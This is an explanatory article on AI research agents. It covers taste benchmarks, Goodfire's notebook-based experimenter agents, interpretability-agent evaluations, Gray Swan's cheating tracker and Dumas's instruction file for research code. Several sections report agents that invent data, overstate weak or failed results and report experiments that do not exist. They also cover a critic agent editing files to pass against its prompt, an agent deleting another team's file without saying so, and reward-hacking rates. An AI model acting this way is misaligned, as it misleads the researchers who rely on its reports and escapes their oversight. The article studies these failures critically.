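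The researchers often disagreed. Before the discussion, researchers outside the pair shared a rater's preference between proposals that answered the same question only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After the discussion, they agreed 68% of the time when the rater reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only these strongly confident, post-discussion preferences, and only when the two proposals' scores were at least two points apart. They estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time on the 92 pairs of proposals that remained.

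The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed on 60% of pairs. The others were near 50%, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the strongest models at general tasks. With 92 pairs, the standard error at chance level is about 5 percentage points, so Fable 5 was only about two standard errors above guessing. Its agreement rose from 48% at the lowest thinking setting to 60% at the highest, but it was the only one of the five models tested that improved with more thinking time both when comparing proposals and when scoring them singly.

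Some of the failures matter to anyone who asks a model which of two projects to pursue. Swapping the order of the proposals shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to. When both proposals answered the same question, removing the question from the prompt improved accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Fable 5 reached 69% on the other 74 pairs. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same setup, it got only about four of the 18 right, which looks like a consistent mistake rather than random guessing. A researcher can avoid some of this by asking in both orders, or by leaving out the question and having the model judge each proposal on its merits.

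When Baig and colleagues showed models some of the researchers' earlier preferences, a few improved, but the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts such as which techniques a particular researcher seemed to like. Pasting a mentor's old feedback into an assistant may therefore not teach it the mentor's taste.

The benchmark measures agreement with researchers, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The setup supports this objection, since each researcher had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes of discussion for 15 proposals, or ten minutes per proposal, and the models could not search the web. A mentor who knows the field and has a week to think about an idea might do much better than 77%, and a model that could read the related papers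 might also improve.

Newer models have not closed the gap under the original conditions. In a November 2026 rerun, Sarah Wang found that two newer models scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Models from 2025 also did poorly on *TastyBench*, an older test described in *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*. They had to predict which papers would gain citations fastest, and giving them summaries of 300 to 400 words on each paper's methods made little difference. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but they don't depend on the opinions of a small group of raters.

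Models do far better when the problem is fixed and the task is to choose experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models as researchers on eight open-ended AI development tasks. The model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the results, and the model chose the next one, until it had used 40 hours on a high-end graphics processor or 120 hours had passed. Scores are based on how much computing an expert would need for the same result. Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, meaning that it got 2.3 times as much out of each hour of computing as the best human attempt, at about a thirtieth of the average cost. The uncertainty range is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but all of it is above the human level.

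The two results are compatible. In TasteVal, every experiment returns a result, so a model can correct a wrong guess. In TASTE, the model gets no feedback and has to match judgements that experts find difficult. The results therefore support asking a model for the next experiment but leaving the choice of project to people for now. They give the least support for using models in Demski's kind of work, because TASTE includes only proposals for experiments and TasteVal includes only tasks with a measurable score.

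### Drafting and the forum's rules

Nanda is willing to let language models do much of his drafting. For the April 2025 post that credits Gemini 2.5 Pro as co-author, he gave the model a long voice memo and some of his past posts. He told 80,000 Hours that he saves prompts for this work. With one, the model writes a response, criticises it and rewrites it. With another, the model asks clarifying questions, guesses the answers and redrafts, and he reads only the final version. He stores the prompts in an app that inserts the full text when he types a short code, because otherwise he wouldn't bother to use them.

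Someone who records an hour-long memo about their research has already decided what to claim and why it matters, and the model has to put that material in order. It can take the style from the past posts. A model given only a title and a few results also has to invent the argument, and it tends to produce something generic.

Nanda is more cautious about newcomers using models to write papers. He recommends models for feedback, especially to people unused to academic style, and for a rough first draft when someone is stuck. But readers can often tell when a model wrote a text, and he tells newcomers not to have it write the whole paper. A model could also help at many other stages of his own method, in which the writer settles on one to three claims, then writes the abstract, a bullet-point outline, the introduction and finally the rest. Nanda thinks the outline is often the best stage for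 feedback, since a missing experiment or an unsupported claim is easy to spot and fix then. A model can also read the draft as someone new to the project would, and list unexplained terms and steps.

LessWrong's moderators wrote in a March 2025 policy that prompting a model for an essay and pasting in the result usually won't meet the site's standards. They said people who use a model to help them write should spend at least one minute per 50 words, or an hour for a 3,000-word post. Writers should also leave out anything they haven't verified or don't understand, and avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. Nanda's memo method can satisfy these rules, since the author already knows the claims and needs to check only that the draft reports them correctly. The people Mills and eggsyntax warned would usually fail to meet the verification rule, however long they spent editing.

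## Goodfire on agents that run interpretability experiments

Nanda's techniques are mostly for people who ask a model questions in a chat window, while the agents in Goodfire's October 2025 post took on whole experiments. Goodfire's own agent, code-named Scribe, writes interpretability code, runs it, looks at the results and decides what to try next. Goodfire's researchers mention Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which have both had several successors since, so readers have to separate the lessons about those models from the lessons about research in general.

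### Software agents and experiment agents

Goodfire distinguishes "developer agents" from "experimenter agents". A developer agent produces software that should be efficient, robust and easy to maintain. An experimenter agent produces a conclusion that should be valid, brief and informative, and its code matters mainly because the conclusion depends on it.

The same language model can write software and run experiments, but companies designed most 2025 agents for software. Public repositories and help forums contain far more examples of good programs than of good experiments. More customers want a bug fixed than a hypothesis tested, and the benchmarks that companies use to compare agents consist mostly of programming tasks that a computer can score.

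An agent adding a feature to a program can usually learn what it needs from the existing code, but much of the knowledge useful for an experiment is elsewhere, such as in a Slack thread about earlier results or a colleague's memory of an idea that failed. Without that knowledge, an agent may spend hours on an approach already known to fail. Standing instructions, like those Dumas wrote, supply some of it, but Goodfire thought even the best instruction file could not replace long-term memory.

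It is also hard to tell an experimenter agent when to stop, because an experiment has no tests to pass. If the agent finds no effect, the effect may be absent, or the agent may have needed to try another layer or prompt. Experienced researchers decide when to stop by intuition, which they can't easily write down for an agent.

### A live notebook

Goodfire's biggest lesson was to give the agent direct access to a running Jupyter notebook. Most agents at the time wrote a script and ran it from the terminal. If a script takes four minutes to load a large model and then crashes on a misspelt variable name, the agent has to correct the name and wait another four minutes to discover the next mistake. In a notebook the model stays in memory, so the agent can fix the faulty cell and rerun it within seconds.

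Scribe sends code to the notebook's running session through a tool and gets back any text, error messages or images it produces. Many interpretability experiments end in a plot, which the agent can look at before it continues. The researcher can also pause between cells to discuss a result and change the plan. Goodfire found other agents' notebook support lacking. An agent that only edits the notebook file leaves the user to run the cells and report what happened. This may be why the MATS fellow who tried Claude in notebooks was so disappointed.

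Notebooks also keep a project tidy. Goodfire found that agents working with scripts tend to make a new copy instead of editing the old one, so the folder fills up with near-identical files and stray images. Scribe puts the code, results and comments for each experiment in one notebook, named with the time and a short description. A reviewer can then see which code produced which figure.

An agent's notebook can still hide the bugs that Hughes and Perez complained about. Restarting it and running every cell from top to bottom would expose many of them, though it would require loading the model again. An agent with a live session can also run any code it writes, so it should work in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can do little damage.

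Goodfire released a basic version of the notebook tool that works with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. marimo, which makes a different Python notebook, has since settled on a similar design. It first let agents read a running notebook but change it only by editing the underlying file. This added overhead, so its newer tool lets agents run code in the live session.

### The ribosomal RNA feature

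The researchers tested an early version of Scribe on a deliberately vague task. They gave it example code for loading the genomics model Evo 2, a sparse autoencoder trained on Evo 2's activations, and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*. Then they asked it to find interesting features related to known biological concepts, without naming any feature or concept.

One way to search is to run the genome through Evo 2, record how strongly each feature activates at each position, and compare the result with a map of known genes. A feature that is strong inside one kind of gene and close to zero elsewhere is a good candidate. Scribe returned a detailed figure and several candidates, including feature 2812, which is active on DNA that codes for ribosomal RNA, a main component of the structures that build proteins in a cell. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported this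 feature in their paper on Evo 2.

The match shows that the feature was real and that Scribe could find it with little guidance. It is weaker evidence that Scribe could make a new discovery. Goodfire published its interpretation of Evo 2 on 20 February 2025, so a model with later training data might have seen the result. Ribosomal RNA is also one of the first things a biologist would look for in a genome.

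Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) showed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* how easily a model's memory can be mistaken for research. They studied circuits, groups of components in a language model that together perform one task. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 a known circuit and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent looked at some results, wrote three to five hypotheses, chose new experiments and repeated the process, making about 14 tool calls per component.

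The agent's explanations often matched those that human researchers had published for the same six tasks. But a much simpler system did about as well. It gave Claude a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in a single step.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude directly about the well-known circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Without running anything, Claude listed the circuit's heads by layer and number and described what they did. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the experiments, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so someone reading its work would probably not have noticed that it knew the answer.

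To see how much the agent depended on its experiments, the researchers mixed the real results with randomly shuffled ones:

(1 − *α*) × original + *α* × shuffled

Claude's accuracy barely changed at lower noise levels but fell sharply once *α* passed 0.7. More noise should make little difference if Claude were only reciting the published answer, so the experimental evidence did matter. The stable scores at lower noise levels are harder to interpret, because Claude might have filled the gaps from memory or still seen the pattern through the noise.

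A similar check would have taken little effort for the Evo 2 test. The researchers could have asked the model about Evo 2's features in a fresh conversation, and renumbered the features at random so that remembering a number wouldn't help. The agent would still have had the advantage of its general knowledge of biology. Goodfire points out that someone who knows only machine learning might see nothing special in the DNA triplets TAA, TAG and TGA. An agent recognises them as the three signals that end a protein.

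Published explanations can also be wrong. One paper described an attention head in the small model Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 new examples and found that the head attended most to that token in only 42% of them. An agent that noticed this would have scored worse if graded against the published explanation.

### Invented data, weak results and false breakthroughs

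The most blatant errors Goodfire saw in its over-optimistic agents were shortcuts. When an agent could not fix a bug or download a dataset, it sometimes made up the data. One agent explained that it would draw "the final log-linear trend that we'd expect to see", which would confirm the hypothesis whatever the real data showed. The agent's reasoning revealed the problem, but someone who saw only the figure might have missed it.

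Agents also described weak results as positive. In Goodfire's example, an agent called an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal". F1 measures how well a method picks out the positive cases in a dataset. It combines precision *P*, the share of the method's "yes" answers that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of true positives that it finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If half the cases are positive, a program that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for precision, recall and F1. On balanced data, the agent's method was therefore no better than a coin toss and worse than always answering "yes".

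The same score could be good on other data. If a fraction *q* of the cases is positive, always answering "yes" scores 2*q*/(1 + *q*), which is 0.18 when one case in ten is positive and 0.5 when one in three is. A researcher can't judge the score without this baseline, so it makes sense to have the agent report both.

Selective reporting has a similar effect. Goodfire saw write-ups that emphasised the one input in 100 that gave a positive result. If each input had a 5% chance of looking positive by luck, about five of the 100 would look positive even with no real effect.

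The third kind of error, which Goodfire calls "eureka"-ing, is mistaking a bug for a discovery. An agent might report 100% accuracy without asking why the task was so easy. For instance, a probe for true and false statements could score perfectly because the code fitted and tested it on the same statements. An experienced researcher would immediately look for a mistake, but these agents tended to accept the score.

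### How often experiments go wrong

Goodfire gives examples of these errors but no rates. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) measured how often interpretability work fails a set of checks. They built an evaluator called MechEvalAgent on Claude Code, using Scribe to run and record the code, and applied it to 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of these, ten replicating known results and ten investigating open questions. The other ten were code repositories from human researchers' papers.

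MechEvalAgent reads the plan, the code and the report, then reruns the experiments. It checks whether the conclusions match the results, whether someone else could reproduce them, and whether the finding holds for another model or new data. More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one check of consistency between plan, results and conclusions.

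These figures overstate how many conclusions were wrong. The evaluator ran three times on each project, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs. If a single run wrongly failed a sound project 5% of the time, requiring three passes would fail it 14% of the time. Many reproducibility failures were ordinary programming errors that the research agent fixed in the next cell. Human repositories had problems too. One had no code for some of the experiments in its paper, and another had a notebook that would not open.

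More worryingly, agents failed to justify their choices or conclusions properly in seven of the 30 projects (23%). One agent was replicating the "Mary and John" circuit. Researchers test a proposed circuit by measuring how much of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one remains when only the circuit is active. A complete circuit should keep nearly 100%. The agent's circuit kept −4.2%, meaning it slightly preferred the wrong name, yet the agent wrote that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suggest that the agent may have remembered the published conclusion.

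In another project, removing the supposed circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as removing random components. In a third, the agent calculated its main score on just the first 20 examples without saying so. It got 0.66, whereas the whole dataset gave 0.72. Using the subset didn't inflate the score, but a reader would have had no reason to suspect that the agent had done so.

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, Tan described an agent whose validation step only checked whether each component was on the list the agent had started with, without running an experiment. Other agents reported ablations (experiments that remove a component to see what changes) that did not exist in their code. Reading an agent's report carefully does not reveal errors like these, because the report describes the right experiment.

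### Critics that read and critics that run the code

Goodfire uses other agents to catch such errors. A critic agent can review a finished experiment and list its errors, flaws in method and other limitations. A critic can also watch the experiment as it runs and intervene when the agent tries a shortcut, before later steps depend on invented data. The third method is to chat with a different model about an experiment in progress. In Goodfire's example, GPT-5 found an error in Claude Sonnet 4's code by reading the transcripts. Using another company's model should help catch errors that come from one model's habits, although Kim, Garg and colleagues found that strong models also share many mistakes.

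The results from MechEvalAgent suggest that critics can be useful. Human experts using the same checklist found 87 problems in the 30 projects, and the evaluator found 67 of them (77%) plus 51 others. If people and the evaluator miss problems independently, the evaluator's 118 problems are also about 77% of the total, which would be about 153, with about 15 missed by both. Both numbers are probably higher in reality, since subtle problems are hard for everyone to find.

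Some of the 51 extra problems were minor. The evaluator often marked repeated blocks of code as redundant when the human experts did not. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them checked each project, so other reviewers might have found more problems.

The two kinds of reviewer caught different mistakes. One expert criticised an agent for switching to GPT-2 Medium without a reason, but the code showed that the agent switched only after the intended model failed to load. In a project on multilingual instructions, the evaluator missed that an agent had presented a score from the translation task as the average for all tasks, but a human noticed.

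The full evaluator, which could run the code, agreed with the human experts on more than 80% of the checks. When Bai and colleagues gave it only the report, or let it read the code without running it, agreement fell to about 45%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on a pass-or-fail check. The restricted evaluators mostly failed too many projects, which would have created extra work for people. A critic that reads a transcript, like GPT-5 in Goodfire's example, can still find a specific bug, but its general verdict on an experiment deserves less trust unless it can rerun the important parts.

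Critics can be over-optimistic too. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the project's files to justify a pass, although its prompt forbade edits. Bai and colleagues had to restrict its file access and tighten the prompts. Researchers could estimate how much a critic misses by planting known errors and counting how many it finds. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, did something similar with a language model that looks for cheating in other models' records. It tested this monitor on cases people had already identified, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

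A critic's rejection may also do little to stop the next agent from cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents on tasks with an automatic check. When the instructions said that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing anyone else's work, 34% cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, and 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat. These rates depend heavily on the set-up, but they suggest removing rejected attempts from the notes or notebooks that later agents read.

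### The time people need for checking

Goodfire's researchers expected human checking to become the main limit on their work. Tan thought that in 2025 checking had already replaced running experiments as the bottleneck. Bai and colleagues' experts spent an average of 2.2 hours checking each project, including rerunning it and testing whether the finding generalised, which makes Tan's view easy to believe. At that rate, someone checking full time could get through 18 projects in a 40-hour week. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to check a project that an agent had produced.

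Goodfire calls the backlog of unchecked work "validation debt" and thinks it is less harmful in research than in software. If agents build a program that nobody understands, people have to keep using agents to fix or extend it. Goodfire calls this "deep" debt. Unread experiments are "shallow" debt, because researchers can ignore them and continue with related questions.

This is true as long as nobody builds on the unread results. But Goodfire also recommends launching several follow-up experiments at once after a successful first one, and if the first result came from a bug, the bug affects all of them. If, for illustration, a quarter of results were seriously wrong, the chance that all three experiments in a chain were sound, with each depending on the one before, would be 0.75³, or 42%. The debt stays small only if someone checks the first result before starting the follow-ups.

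Goodfire has since turned its internal agent work into a product called Silico, and much of the design is meant to make checking easier. In *Thinking in Silico*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Balsam said the user should feel like the head of a laboratory with a hundred graduate students. The interface lets users trace a result back to the work behind it. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* also advertises an agent that learns over time, which would address the memory problem of 2025.

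Silico costs $1,000 a month for five to ten autonomous experiments a week, and the company aims to raise that allowance to between ten and twenty. If each experiment took 2.2 hours to check, a researcher would spend 11 to 22 hours a week checking them all now, and 22 to 44 at the target. Few users will check everything so thoroughly. Most will have to decide which experiments to skim, and a critic that reruns the code could help them choose.

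### Whether better models have solved the problem

Goodfire expected many of these failures to disappear as models improved. A year later, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides a partial test of that prediction. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched the tracker in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating to include tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

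| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Some of the results support Goodfire. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models all did far better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But general ability doesn't explain all the differences between models. Opus 5 was one of the strongest models available, and it still cheated in one run out of seven. The cheating rates of Google's Neon and Hydrogen differ by more than a factor of two, though Gray Swan dates their reports only six days apart. The differences probably also reflect how each company trains its models.

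Small gaps near the top of the ranking mean little. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so its position is uncertain. Gray Swan also has ties to the industry it ranks. It pays for the public tests itself but sells private evaluations to developers, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI, according to PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools*. These ties are not evidence that the results are wrong, and the company publishes its data for each model and environment.

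Even a low rate of cheating adds up over many experiments. If models cheated as often in real experiments as in Gray Swan's scenarios, a researcher who ran 20 experiments a week would have a 57% chance of at least one case of cheating each week with Opus 5.5 and a 15% chance with GPT-6.2 Astra. Real experiments may offer fewer opportunities to cheat, or they may offer more, because blocked downloads are common and nobody has written a test for the answer.

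Gray Swan's test also covers only cheating, the first of the three failures Goodfire describes. An agent isn't cheating if it honestly reports an F1 score of 0.5 and calls it promising, or if it mistakes the effect of its own bug for a real result. These are errors of judgement, and the newest models' low cheating rates give no direct evidence about them. Until someone measures these errors in current models, a researcher still has reason to ask for the baseline score, look for a bug behind a perfect result, and read the code for any claim that matters.

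## Clément Dumas's instruction file for research code

Goodfire's agents lacked long-term memory, so they could repeat a mistake that a researcher had already corrected. Coding agents can partly avoid this with a text file of standing instructions, which the software around the model loads into its context at the start of each session. The file is usually called CLAUDE.md for Claude Code and AGENTS.md for Codex. Dumas's file, *This is research code*, has grown since Claude Opus 4.5 quoted eight of its rules for research code in the companion post. It now has 14 such rules, and five of the six new ones concern tests and errors. It also lists the commands that start jobs on Dumas's computing cluster, and ends with a note telling Claude that it is a valued collaborator.

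### Why a crash is better than a default value

Dumas's first rule is that Claude must "never, NEVER, NEVEEEEEER" use placeholder values or try-except blocks. A placeholder is a made-up value used when the real one is missing. A try-except block is Python code that catches an error and does something else instead of stopping the program.

Code in a product should often catch errors and keep running. If the recommendations in an online shop fail to load, the shop can show its bestsellers instead, and the customer may never notice. Programmers call this defensive programming. *Writing scientific code using agents* (2025), a guide on the Matsen group's website at Fred Hutch, calls doing this silently "hugely problematic for science", because a scientist needs to know immediately that something is wrong. According to the guide, Claude writes defensive code by default because its training suits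 the average programming job.

Suppose a researcher sends a model 1,000 harmful requests to measure how often it refuses, and 200 calls fail because the service is overloaded. The code catches each error and saves an empty reply, which the scoring function marks as "did not refuse". The model refuses 400 of the other 800 requests, a rate of 50%, but the program reports 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. Because the program doesn't crash and 40% looks plausible, the researcher may not notice the error.

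In general, if a fraction *f* of the calls fail and the model refuses a fraction *r* of the rest, the program reports *r*(1 − *f*). A larger sample doesn't remove this error. Suppose a second model also refuses 50% of the requests, but the researcher tests it on a day when no calls fail. The two models then seem to differ by 10 percentage points, which is about 4.5 times the standard error of the difference and would pass any ordinary significance test.

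Leaving out the failed calls gives 50%, which is a fair estimate only if they failed at random. If a filter blocked the most harmful requests, the model would probably have refused most of the missing ones. The rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and the silent version reports 40% as if it were measured.

Read literally, Dumas's rule also forbids retrying a failed call, which seems too strict for an experiment that makes thousands of calls overnight. A reasonable compromise is to retry a few times, record any calls that still fail as missing, and stop the program before it calculates a rate. If the code saves each reply as it arrives, as Hughes and Perez recommend, a crash loses little work.

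Some evidence suggests that AI-written code hides more failures than human-written code. Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, ran an automatic scanner over 955 files attributed to AI and 955 written by people. It flagged 0.435 serious problems per AI file and 0.242 per human file, a ratio of 1.8. Typically, a function fails to save some data, logs a warning and returns the status "ok". Parris suspects that training on human ratings causes this, since raters punish a crash more than a wrong answer, but counting patterns in files can't test that. Some of the patterns may be deliberate. When Parris had a language model look for the same problems, it reported about one for every 44 that the scanner found. Either the scanner raises many false alarms or models overlook this kind of code, so a researcher who wants to enforce the rule should search the files for the word "except" as well as asking a model to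 review them.

Banning try-except blocks doesn't help with failures that raise no error. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes tests of agents that queried online services through search tools. In 94 of 192 complete runs, the last response contained no data. The agents tried a different search value in only 11 of those runs, and none of the new values worked. One agent replaced "information security" with "security" and then "cybersecurity", but had no way to learn which term the service accepted. After silent failures, agents falsely reported that nothing existed in 41% of cases and invented a figure in 12%. Research code should therefore also stop when a query that ought to return something comes back empty.

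### Array shapes and small edits

Dumas also wants Claude to assert the shapes of tensors, the arrays that hold a model's activations. An assertion is a line that stops the program if a stated condition is false. Suppose a linear probe outputs its predictions as a 64-by-1 column, while the labels are in a flat list of 64. If the code subtracts one from the other, PyTorch, the standard library for this work, produces a 64-by-64 table of differences between every prediction and every label. Training still lowers the average squared difference, but that average is lowest when every prediction equals the average label, so the probe learns nothing about individual statements. The researcher may then conclude that the information isn't in the activations. An assertion that the two shapes match would stop the run before training begins.

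Other rules make Claude's changes easier to review. Since Dumas lets Claude act without asking permission, the changed lines are often his best record of what it did. He asks for targeted edits and no duplicated code. Claude shouldn't rewrite a file when he only asked to split it, though it may suggest improvements. He also wants operations on whole arrays instead of loops, which are slow on a GPU. To check such code, *Writing scientific code using agents* recommends that the researcher first write a slow version with nested loops that is obviously correct, then use its output to test the fast one.

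An agent can hide a failure by deleting the test, so Dumas tells Claude to leave failing tests in place and report the problem. He also forbids "blind fixing", or trying random changes without understanding the error, because an unexpected crash may indicate a deeper bug.

The July bug in Dumas's own project, which went unnoticed because a function was missing, shows why it matters to find a bug's cause. Fixing it would have taken little effort, but would have left open whether the July results were sound. Claude compared the code before and after each change using git worktrees, which put several past versions of a project in separate folders. It found that the missing function, `collate_samples`, had disappeared when somebody reorganised the code on 24 July. The results dated from 21 July, so they came from the older version. Claude posted this timeline on the project's GitHub page. The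 dates rule out the reorganisation as a source of error, but they don't prove that the older code was correct. If the researchers had saved the code's version number with each result, they could have seen in seconds which version produced it.

### Revising the file

Dumas changes the file whenever something goes wrong. In one session he complained that Claude sat waiting for its background agents. Claude drafted an instruction to start the agents, end its turn and handle each result as it came in, and Dumas added it. In the current file this instruction is at the top, with several capitalised NEVERs, which may mean the first version didn't fully work.

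Many programmers do the same. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 99 developers, and 78% said they edit their rules to correct AI errors, typically by adding a prohibition. The researchers also followed 160 rule changes in open-source projects, measuring how well each project complied with the rule in the five saved versions before the change and the five after it. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. But it was already 76% in the version that contained the rule change, so the developers had probably often updated the code at the same time, and the rise can't be credited to the new wording alone.

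### Documentation packaged for agents

An agent also has to know the libraries it uses. In 2025, a group of safety researchers looked at the mistakes coding agents made with different packages. The agents made small errors with PyTorch, such as using an argument that some versions lack, but they often misunderstood what interpretability packages were for. They repeatedly struggled with NNsight, a tool for reading and changing a model's internals, even when they had working examples.

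The group tried several remedies. They combined a whole package into a single text file, as Nanda does with the source files he gives to chat models, but most of the text in a large package is irrelevant to any one task. They also tried having Cursor index the documentation, but the safety packages they tried either had no suitable documentation or had it in a format that Cursor couldn't index well.

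Their third idea resembles Dumas's method, applied to a library. An agent works through typical tasks and records each misunderstanding and its solution in a guide. A new agent then receives only this guide and a task, and its mistakes lead to further revisions. The group produced some example guides with Claude 3.7 and Cursor. They had not measured how much the guides helped, and urged others to build benchmarks for this.

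They also noticed that agents trying to fix an error in the evaluation code, such as a shape mismatch, sometimes changed the code in ways that could accidentally raise or lower the score. They suggested deciding in advance which files an agent may edit.

Seer, an open-source library for interpretability agents, implements several of these ideas. The user lists the models, files and code repositories an agent needs, and Seer sets them up on a rented GPU with a live notebook. It includes functions for recording activations and adding steering vectors, so the agent doesn't have to write its own. In a stricter mode, the agent can call only the functions the researcher has chosen, so it can't access the evaluation code. Seer also provides its documentation as one long page of text for models to read.

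In one Seer tutorial, an agent investigates a version of Google's Gemma model that researchers trained to assume the user is a woman. Seer hides the model's name from the agent because the name includes "user-female", which would give away the answer. A typical experiment takes 10 to 60 minutes on a GPU that costs one or two dollars an hour.

### Whether instruction files help

Several controlled tests from 2026 compare agents with and without an instruction file on real tasks from open-source projects. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 300 established tasks and on 138 new ones from 12 projects whose developers had already written a file. Files the agents generated themselves lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the established tasks and 2% on the new ones, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was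 statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised costs by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%.

The agents did follow the instructions. They ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Most generated files contained an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help the agents find the relevant code sooner.

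Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result from 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53% without a file and 56% with it, while Codex passed 59% and 57%. With so few tasks, the experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting even a 30-point effect. Khatri's analysis of the near misses is more informative, and it attributes them to mistakes in designing or connecting parts of the code that no fact in the file would have prevented.

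One warning did seem to change Claude's behavior. The file for one project said that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude ran the suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. Only a handful of tasks showed this, and Khatri treats the result as exploratory.

Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, found savings, unlike Gloaguen and colleagues, who found extra costs. On 124 small changes, Codex's median time was 29% lower with an AGENTS.md file, and it wrote 17% fewer tokens. But the median total number of tokens, including those the model read, rose by 1%. Lulla and colleagues didn't test whether the code worked, so the faster runs may have produced worse code.

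The most favourable result comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. They selected 58 tasks that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved on some attempts but not others. It passed 50% of them without rules and 57% to 64% with seven kinds of rule file. Files picked at random from GitHub did as well as a carefully chosen set, and they conclude that the presence of rules matters more than their content. They calculate that all seven would beat the baseline by luck less than 1% of the time, but this treats the comparisons as independent. All seven share one baseline run, so an unlucky run would make every file look good. In their next experiment, the same agent averaged 60% without rules over three runs, so much of the gain may be noise.

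### Which rules the evidence favours

Claude's post argues that a specific "don't do X" helps more than "do Y well". Zhang and colleagues found some support for this when they removed 18 rules one at a time and reran 35 tasks. The three rules whose removal clearly worsened the results were all prohibitions, and the four whose removal improved them were all positive instructions, such as following the existing code style. Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" had the largest effect, lowering the pass rate by 20 points, but even this result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for 18 comparisons. And when they tested each rule alone, the ban on new dependencies, one of the three helpful prohibitions, was among the worst. Claude failed four of 17 tasks that it had solved before, when about two failures would be expected by chance.

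These experiments also count a task as solved when the code passes hidden tests. That has little to do with Dumas's main concern, because code that hides errors can often pass. *Precedent or Intent?* (2026) is more relevant because it measures whether agents follow a convention. The agents had to extend programs whose existing code all broke the convention the researchers wanted. Without guidance, they copied the old code in all 60 runs. A written rule changed this in 59 of 60 runs, and a code example alone did so in 38 of 60. In a separate experiment, rules in a CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md file worked in all 60 runs. Nearly all the programs still passed their tests. The conventions concerned data formats, so a rule against silent errors may not work as well, but an agent can probably follow one even in a project full of try-except blocks.

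The evidence therefore favours short rules about things an agent can't work out from the code, such as an unusual command, a slow test suite or a local convention. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly says that narrow rules could plausibly help prevent particular failures, but advises against assuming that a standing file helps. Some of the most routine lines in Dumas's file have the best support. For example, he tells Claude to manage packages with uv, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. General descriptions of a project have the least support. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) had agents rebuild five small libraries from every combination of five kinds of instruction, and found that adding more kinds wasn't reliably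 better.

Several of Claude's other claims rest only on impressions. It writes that the emphasis in "NEVEEEEEER" makes the rule stick, that a short mantra against hiding failures puts it in the right frame of mind, and that it works better when Dumas treats it as a collaborator. Claude doesn't remember its earlier sessions, so it couldn't compare its work with and without these things. The claim about the mantra is at least plausible. Cai and colleagues review research that found agents follow rules less reliably as they write more code in a session, and repeating a rule might counteract this. Dumas could easily test the emphasis by giving Claude the same 20 tasks with a plain and an emphatic version of the rule, then counting the try-except blocks.

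## Advice on supervising many research agents

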